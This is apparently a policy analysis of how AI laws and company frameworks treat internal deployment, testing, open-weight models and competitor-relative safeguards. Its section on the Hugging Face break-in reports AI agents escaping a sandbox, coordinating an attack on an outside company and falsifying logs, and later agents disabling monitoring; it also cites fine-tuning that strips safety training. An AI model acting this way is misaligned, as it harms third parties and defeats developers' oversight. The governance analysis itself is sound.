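The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to important agents that only employees use as well as to public models. The company must have safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and it also needs them during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

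Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, during which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

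Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the framework's thresholds for AI research. "Large-scale" raises the same problem as California's "extensively". Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports than on a fixed test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Anthropic has sometimes gone further in practice, as when it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of its Mythos Preview model for alignment problems before allowing wide internal use. It had not done this for any earlier model.

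As written, Google DeepMind's rule is the clearest of the three because it explicitly requires someone to approve a model for internal deployment. A one-day review is better than none, but it can't reveal much about how a model behaves over weeks of work, which is when OpenAI's long-running model went wrong.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

By late 2026, AI companies and their critics were debating whether the strongest models should stay in-house. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time to fix the flaws it can find. But it does nothing about a model that misbehaves on the company's own computers, and it lets the company keep using the model to build a stronger one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.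 Withholding a model is therefore only a partial safety measure, and under the state laws it also removes the duty to publish a report.

The same debate also covered whether outsiders can see in-house models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with the same access as employees. The arrangement now gives outsiders some view of internal use at OpenAI, but the company agreed to it voluntarily and no law would prevent the company from ending it.

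### In-house medical tests

American medicine has decades of experience with an exception for products that stay in-house. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs and runs itself, instead of buying a kit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained broad power over medical devices in 1976. It later took the position that this power covered in-house tests, but generally chose not to use it on them. Another federal agency oversaw the laboratories, under a law that did not require them to prove each test was medically valid before using it.

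The policy made sense at first because most in-house tests were simple, and hospital laboratories ran them in small numbers for their own patients, whose doctors might notice a wrong result. Later, commercial laboratories built large businesses on complex tests for cancer and genetic disease, using samples posted from all over the country. These still counted as in-house tests because the laboratories sold results rather than kits.

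Theranos, a start-up that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, used this exception. It kept its machines in its own laboratories and from 2013 sold results to customers at Walgreens pharmacies. The FDA reviewed almost none of its tests. Employees who distrusted the results went to a journalist and to regulators. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015, laboratory inspectors found serious faults, and Theranos voided two years of results from its machines. A jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Theranos also lied and broke laboratory rules that did apply to it, so the exception doesn't explain the whole affair. But an FDA review would have required evidence that the machines worked before patients relied on them.

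In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would end the exception in stages over four years but exempt most existing tests from advance review. Trade associations sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas annulled the rule. The judge held that an in-house test is a professional service and not a device, so the FDA had never had the power it had long declined to use. The agency did not appeal. The court based its decision on the wording of the statute, not on the FDA's delay, but the delay meant that the question reached court only after thousands of tests depended on the answer. The dispute over "own use" in the AI Act is at a much earlier stage, and fewer businesses depend on the outcome.

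In-house AI is also harder to observe than an in-house medical test. A patient who gets a wrong result can go to another laboratory, as some Theranos customers did, but people outside the company may never see anything an in-house AI model produces.

Requiring permission also has drawbacks, as the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United States showed. After the government declared a public health emergency, laboratories needed FDA authorisation for in-house COVID tests, although they could introduce most other tests without it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an authorised test by 4 February 2020, but a faulty component prevented most public health laboratories from using it. Several university laboratories had working tests but could not use them on patients. At the University of Washington, the virologist Alex Greninger emailed an application and then learned that he also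 had to post a paper copy.

On 29 February the FDA began allowing qualified laboratories to start testing once they had checked their own tests, provided that they notified the agency and applied for authorisation within 15 business days. By then the virus had been spreading around Seattle for weeks. An AI developer might face a similar delay if it needed permission to use a new model in-house to fix a security flaw that attackers were already exploiting. But the FDA's reviews found problems with the design or validation of 82 tests among 125 applications from laboratories for COVID tests.

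## Research, training and testing

AI laws generally give developers more freedom while they train and test a model than they do after people depend on it. The AI Act excludes research in two provisions, and SB 53 leaves some testing out of its definitions of deployment and a reportable incident. These exceptions make the most sense when an experiment's effects stay inside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

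### The AI Act's two exclusions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are specifically developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". The exclusion has no time limit and lasts as long as that remains their only purpose.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes any research, testing or development that takes place before a provider puts the system or model on the market or into service. The exclusion applies whatever the purpose of the work, so a company can rely on it while building a commercial product. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies. Neither Article 2(8) nor Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models built solely for scientific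 research, requires researchers to notify anyone.

Suppose a university builds software that ranks job applicants, to study how such software discriminates. Article 2(6) exempts the software while only the researchers use it. If the university later sells it to employers, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Some of those duties concern how the provider designed the system and chose its data, and the researchers may not have kept records of this because they didn't need them at the time. If the university had planned to sell the software all along, Article 2(6) would not have applied, because science was not the sole purpose, but Article 2(8) would still have exempted the work done before the sale.

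Giving research software away is legally less clear than selling it. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that the Act's research exclusion, Article 2(6), mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, which can include offering it as a free download. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, so a research group could be covered by the exclusion throughout a project and then lose it by doing so.

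The main counterargument is that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which does not seem to describe a university posting a model alongside a paper. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act uses the term broadly enough to include professional work outside business. The counterargument better fits the Act's stated aim of not interfering with science, but no court has settled the point. Wernick and Meding want the European Union to confirm that researchers may publish, perhaps under a label showing that the work does not yet comply with the Act, and to stop companies from releasing commercial products in the same way.

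They also argue that the research exclusions don't cover practices the Act bans, such as social scoring. This seems wrong for a system built only for scientific research, because Article 2(6) excludes such a system from the whole Act, including the bans.

A company model that speeds up commercial research is a harder case. Suppose a drug company trains a model to propose new molecules, and its chemists use it every day. Article 2(8) stops applying once the company puts the model into service for its own use. Article 2(6) might still apply, since the chemists are doing science, though to develop products. Wernick and Meding read "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) as ruling out systems that may also serve product-oriented research, although they note that some commentators would treat work at corporate units such as Google Health as scientific.

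The two exclusions also fit poorly when an AI developer uses an in-house model to run experiments for its next commercial model. Whether the duties for general-purpose models then apply to the in-house model depends on how the dispute over recital 97 is resolved.

The limit on real-world tests matters most when an experiment affects people who are not researchers. Suppose a hospital tests software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Running the software on last year's records falls under Article 2(8)'s exclusion for testing, but the exclusion no longer applies once the software ranks patients who are waiting for treatment, even if it is months away from sale. A research hospital might invoke Article 2(6) instead, but staff who use the rankings to decide whom to treat first are using the software for care as well as for science.

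The developer of the hospital software can then test in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that a public authority supervises, or follow the Act's separate rules for real-world tests. Those rules require a testing plan approved by the national authority, the informed consent of the people involved, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six.

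### Why research gets an exception

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document its design and data, and plan for technical failures, and can be fined up to €15 million for failing to do so. University groups rarely have a compliance department to handle these duties. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise for them, and that the threat of having to meet them could discourage people from publishing work that would make AI more trustworthy.

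The case for exempting safety testing is stronger, because a good test often produces the behaviour that a law is meant to prevent. Testers have to instruct a model to hack, often with its safeguards turned off, to find out whether it can, and they have to give it an opportunity to deceive its developer to find out whether it will. If a law counted each instance of this behaviour in testing as a reportable incident, the most careful developers would file the most reports, and any developer could file fewer by testing less.

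Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a similar problem with duties that begin only when a company does a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. They would set minimum requirements, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and accept a brief notice while engineers are still dealing with an incident.

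These arguments justify leniency about what a model does within a test. They are much weaker when a test harms outsiders, who never agreed to take part. A developer that had to report such harm might still test less, but it could also contain its tests better so that it had no harm to report, which is what the public would want.

### How SB 53 treats testing

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" to exclude giving outsiders access to a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A developer can therefore send an unfinished model to an outside evaluator such as METR without first publishing a transparency report. This seems sensible, since the evaluator's findings may belong in that report.

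A "primary" purpose test is looser than the AI Act's "sole" purpose test. Suppose a developer gives 300 companies early access to a model for four months at its normal price and asks them for comments. Some send detailed notes on the model's faults, while others just use it in their business. The developer could call this an evaluation, and it doesn't have to tell the state that it has done so.

The law still covers some testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it, and a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it protects unreleased model weights. A large developer that breaks its own framework during a test risks a penalty.

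The duty to report incidents also applies before release, but only to a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four types of event. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers usually have 15 days to report, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

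Earlier versions of the bill had broader reporting requirements. Winshell reported that legislators weakened the duty to report hacking, and a California Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those that result in harm. The law's chapter on whistleblowers keeps a slightly broader definition, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt.

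### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

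The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The agents had gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications.

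Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is easy to confirm for three of the four types of incident.

| Type of incident under SB 53 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
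| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | A cyberattack without human supervision, but far less harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

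An incident must meet several conditions to count as the fourth type. The first is deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether this condition was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings about falsified logs, published in late August, make deception much easier to argue. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before those findings were published.

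The exclusion for evaluations is also open to interpretation. KQED reads it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better because "this behavior" refers back to the deceptive techniques, so the exclusion should not cover deception that merely occurs during a hacking test.

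The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited damage, and the law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. But hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company together without their developer noticing, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "evading the control" of a developer. A developer could reasonably have concluded in July that it owed no report, and by September that conclusion was much weaker but still defensible.

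The developer also needs to know a lot about an incident to tell whether it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to provide this kind of information. The state would have learned little even from a report, because the form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California does, so a similar break-in would raise the same doubts there once their laws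 take effect.

### Proposals to extend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI requested changes that would extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

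The amendment would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring anyone to prove deception or wait for an injury. But its narrow definition of a serious incident would leave out an agent that shut down another company's computers without exposing any data, and one that did all its damage inside its developer's own network. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Under the company's proposed definition, this would count as a serious incident only if a third party's information was also at risk.

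A federal bill has a broader exception for testing than California's law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would require reports of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.)

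Since the break-in began in a structured test, a developer could argue that it wouldn't have to report such an event. The better reading is probably that agents attacking a real company are no longer part of the test. The bill could easily make this explicit but doesn't, perhaps because its draft dates from 13 July, before the break-in became public.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. That is fair, but only a new law can change SB 53's definitions, including that of an incident.

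### California's lawsuit

An incident that SB 53 does not cover can still violate other laws. SB 53 expressly adds its duties to those under existing law and leaves existing remedies in place. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by the public.

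The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, assured the public that it was watching closely, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27.

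OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the company's published investigations and new safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but this doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

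The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. The orders would probably matter far more to the company than the penalties.

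The suit makes it harder to call SB 53's exceptions a complete gap in the law, but general laws are a poor substitute for a duty to report. The state has to learn about an incident before it can sue, and OpenAI had already announced this one. California served its investigative subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after the announcement. If OpenAI had kept quiet and Hugging Face had never traced the attack, the state might not have known to investigate.

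### Scientific whaling

Governments have argued for decades over a much older research exception in the 1946 whaling convention, which allows a member government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets each permit's conditions and the number of whales it covers, and killing whales under a permit is exempt from the convention's other rules. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, whose scientists can criticise a research plan but not block it. The convention also says the whales should be processed as far as practicable, so selling the meat is not in itself an abuse.

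This exception became far more valuable when the commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and began a research programme there the next season. The programme killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 years, and the meat went on sale. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, roughly twice the earlier target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

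Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, arguing that Japan's JARPA II research programme was really commercial whaling. In March 2014 the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as science, but then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test was objective, so the court didn't need to decide what Japanese officials privately intended, and it didn't accept the government's own view of the programme as conclusive.

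JARPA II did badly on this test. Japan had not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, or adequately explained how it chose the number of whales to kill. One aim was to study competition between whale species, but in the programme's first seven seasons the fleet caught only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and Japan left the aims and targets unchanged. By the time of the judgment, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

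The same comparison would work for the 300 companies with early access to an AI model. If the developer had written down what it wanted to learn, chosen the number of companies accordingly and changed the model in response to their comments, its claim to be evaluating the model would be credible. The claim would fail if the developer had collected the fees and left the comments unread, whatever its managers said they intended. But the court could make this comparison only because Japan had published its research plans and reported its catches. A developer that relies on SB 53's exclusion for evaluation doesn't have to create any comparable record.

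After the ruling, Japan cancelled its Antarctic catch for the following season but did not end its research whaling. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living marine resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It then began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, even though an expert panel of the commission had found that the proposal didn't demonstrate a need to kill them. When Japan left the convention in June 2019, it stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and the next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

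## Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. The developer can't take the parameters back, see who uses them or switch the model off. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, and an American federal testing scheme reportedly exempts them entirely. The American state laws make no exception for them.

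Under SB 53, releasing a model's weights counts as deploying the model, so a frontier developer must publish the usual transparency report, and a large frontier developer must still follow its safety framework. Other duties lose most of their effect once the weights are public. The duty to protect weights covers only unreleased ones. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but when other people run the model on their own computers, the developer has no logs that would reveal one.

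### Lighter duties under the AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties, as do chatbots that must disclose that they are AI. An open-source program that sorts holiday photos is therefore exempt, but one that ranks job applicants is not, even if a university releases it. Wernick and Meding worry that researchers may lose the research exclusion by publishing their code. The open-source exemption helps some of these researchers, but not those who study high-risk uses.

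General-purpose models get narrower relief, which ends if the model poses systemic risk.

| Does the provider have to... | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| write technical documentation for regulators? | No | Yes |
| inform companies that build on the model? | No | Yes |
| appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere? | No | Yes |
| have a copyright policy? | Yes | Yes |
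| publish a summary of the training data? | Yes | Yes |
| evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents? | No | Yes |

Open developers are exempt from the documentation duties on the reasoning that they already publish much of what the documentation would contain. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Weights reveal little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and data still apply.

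The EU AI Act reasonably withdraws its relief from open models that pose systemic risk. But a capable open model below the Act's compute threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1, keeps the relief unless the AI Office designates it as posing systemic risk.

### Which licences count as open

Constantino and van der Linden object that the Act leaves the meaning of "free and open source licences" unclear. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 clarify much of this for general-purpose models. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model without payment. It may require them to credit the developer and include narrow, proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

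Licences that bar only some commercial use are harder to judge. Meta's Llama licences let almost anyone use the models commercially, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission. Under the guidelines, a cap on user numbers disqualifies a licence, as does a ban on commercial use. This rule is reasonable if the relief is meant to reward developers who give their work away, because Meta could still charge its largest rivals. But the rule has little to do with safety, since outsiders can inspect the weights and criminals can misuse them whatever the licence allows.

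"Open-weight" is therefore a looser label than "free and open-source". Amazon (2026) describes Ergo, released on 1 December, as "fully open-weights", while The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that the licence involves trade-offs for businesses. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence terms determine whether Ergo qualifies for relief in Europe.

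### The federal testing scheme

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), doesn't mention open models. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models", under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

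The White House framework that officials presented to AI companies on 4 August exempts open models made by American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). It asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability for government review. According to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Even without the exemption, the framework would not reach Chinese open models, because it relies on developers wanting the American government's goodwill, as *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) explains.

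These details come from people who spoke to reporters, because the White House has kept the framework private. The public has the text of the order but not the benchmark, the threshold or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the scheme as a "de facto" licensing system. Industry executives had likewise told The Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

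The exemption may be temporary. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, quotes a White House official who expects to include open models within months. They would face testing once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The framework is still private, so outsiders can't check whether officials have made this change.

People outside the government also can't tell how the framework defines "open". Suppose a company sells access to a model for three months and then publishes the weights. It might claim the exemption from the start because it planned an open release, and outsiders wouldn't know whether the claim was valid. The exemption is harder to abuse when the open release is immediate, since the company has to give rivals its product to skip a test.

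### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Ergo, was about six months behind. The federal scheme tests hacking ability, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) put that gap at six to seven months. GPT-5.6 became publicly available in July 2026. If the gap holds, an open model should match its hacking ability in January or February 2027.

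The gap varies greatly between tasks, as scores published by Amazon show:

| Test (percentage solved) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

The open models lead on the coding test but are far behind on the other two. Amazon chose the tests and has a model to promote, though Ergo doesn't compare well with its closed rivals on the private tasks. If an exemption ended when open models "caught up", its end date would depend heavily on which test the government used.

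### Arguments for the exemption

Open weights let outsiders look for faults that a closed developer might miss or hide. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues that this scrutiny may be one of the most important routes to safe AI. Outside scrutiny does help, but if it starts at release, the faults it finds are already in copies that nobody can recall. A government test before release would delay that scrutiny by about a month, so its benefits are a better reason to publish weights than to exempt them from the test.

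The letter also argues that open models increase competition and make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Testing has fixed costs, which burden small developers most, and a delay could help Chinese rivals. But the exemption also covers large developers such as Nvidia. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a scheme covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reported. According to 凤凰网科技, some officials feared that the exemption would hurt open models, because businesses might avoid a cheaper model without government approval.

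A stronger argument for exemptions is that a developer can't supervise people who run its model on their own machines, so it would be unfair to penalise it for failing to. This is a good reason to excuse the developer from monitoring users after release, but not from testing the model beforehand. Testing is just as feasible for an open model as for a closed one, and it matters more because the developer can't correct a mistake later.

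### Arguments against it

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively forced the company to disable them worldwide. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the reported trigger was a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its filters, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No order could have withdrawn the models if Anthropic had published their weights.

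Defenders of open models can argue that a recall achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is already free to download. This is a fair point about later open models at a given capability level, but the first has no such rival when it is released.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained Meta's models to stop refusing most harmful requests, using one GPU and less than $200. The AI Act is unlikely to apply to someone who does this, because under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

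Closed models' safeguards also fail, as Fable 5's did, but their developers can repair them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a better approach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) did this with texts relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. The method looks less promising for preventing hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

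The short gap between open and closed models makes the exemption riskier, since abilities that the government wants to test in closed models soon appear in open ones without a test. The best reply is that the delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with a closed model before attackers get an open model that is as good. But this only protects organisations that fix flaws within a few months. The executive order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those to receive help with cybersecurity.

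These arguments support excusing developers of open-weight models from duties that require control over users, but not from testing before release. The AI Act comes fairly close to this because its exemptions for open models don't cover those with systemic risk. The federal exemption, as first reported, is much harder to defend, because testing before release is the scheme's main requirement for developers.

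### Encryption source code

The US government faced a similar problem when it restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Posting the code online could count as exporting it, but printing it in a book did not. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, exploited this by printing its source code in books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into a computer.

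Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech, though the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The controls were also failing in practice. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999.

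In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code without an export licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. This exception didn't cover code whose users owed a royalty on products they built with it, so here too the terms of the software licence mattered. In 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for most published code but kept it for non-standard encryption.

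The department applied the same principle to AI in January 2025. Its rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not to export published weights. The department abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The encryption rules show that an exemption can keep a duty that is very easy to meet. People sent the government one email saying what they were publishing, and this delayed nobody. The rules also show how hard it is to control something through licenses when people can copy it and foreigners already make it. Both points apply to open-weight models, particularly with a Chinese model in the lead.

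But encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Criminals can use it to hide messages from the police, but not to break into a hospital. A model that is good at hacking can help the hospital find its weaknesses or help an attacker exploit them, and the attacker needs only one that the hospital has missed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models to sensors and lasers, which also have civilian and military uses and are subject to export controls. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for models, since programmers read source code to exchange ideas but can't read billions of weights that way.

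Officials also knew what an encryption program did before its author published it, whereas even a model's developer may not know what the model can do until someone tests it. Notice on the day of release would therefore come too late for a frontier model. Notice a few weeks earlier, with test results, would still leave the developer free to publish and would give likely targets some time to prepare.

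## Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

Some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards, or go ahead without a pause, if a competitor has a comparable model with weaker safeguards. The argument is that the company's own safeguards no longer achieve much, because a criminal it turns away can use the competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found explicit or implied versions of this clause in at least six of thirteen frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

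All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The measure is sensible, but much depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, as METR records, so a rival's new release can't change the result. A baseline made up of competitors' current models changes whenever a competitor releases a new one.

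### What the clauses say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most detailed clause. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area of risk if another company develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" the facts and meet several further conditions. Google DeepMind and Meta have shorter clauses with fewer conditions. Anthropic's policy now instead lists the situations in which the company would hold itself to a stricter standard.

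| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What about rivals matters? | Whether Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have strong safety measures | A rival's model has High or Critical capability without "comparable safeguards" | "Other publicly available models" are about as capable and have weaker security | Whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
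| What depends on it? | Whether Anthropic must delay a very capable model | The safeguards OpenAI requires | The recommended level of security | Whether the model counts as critical at all |
| What conditions apply? | Board approval if comparison with rivals plays a major role in going ahead | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | None in the clause | None in the clause |
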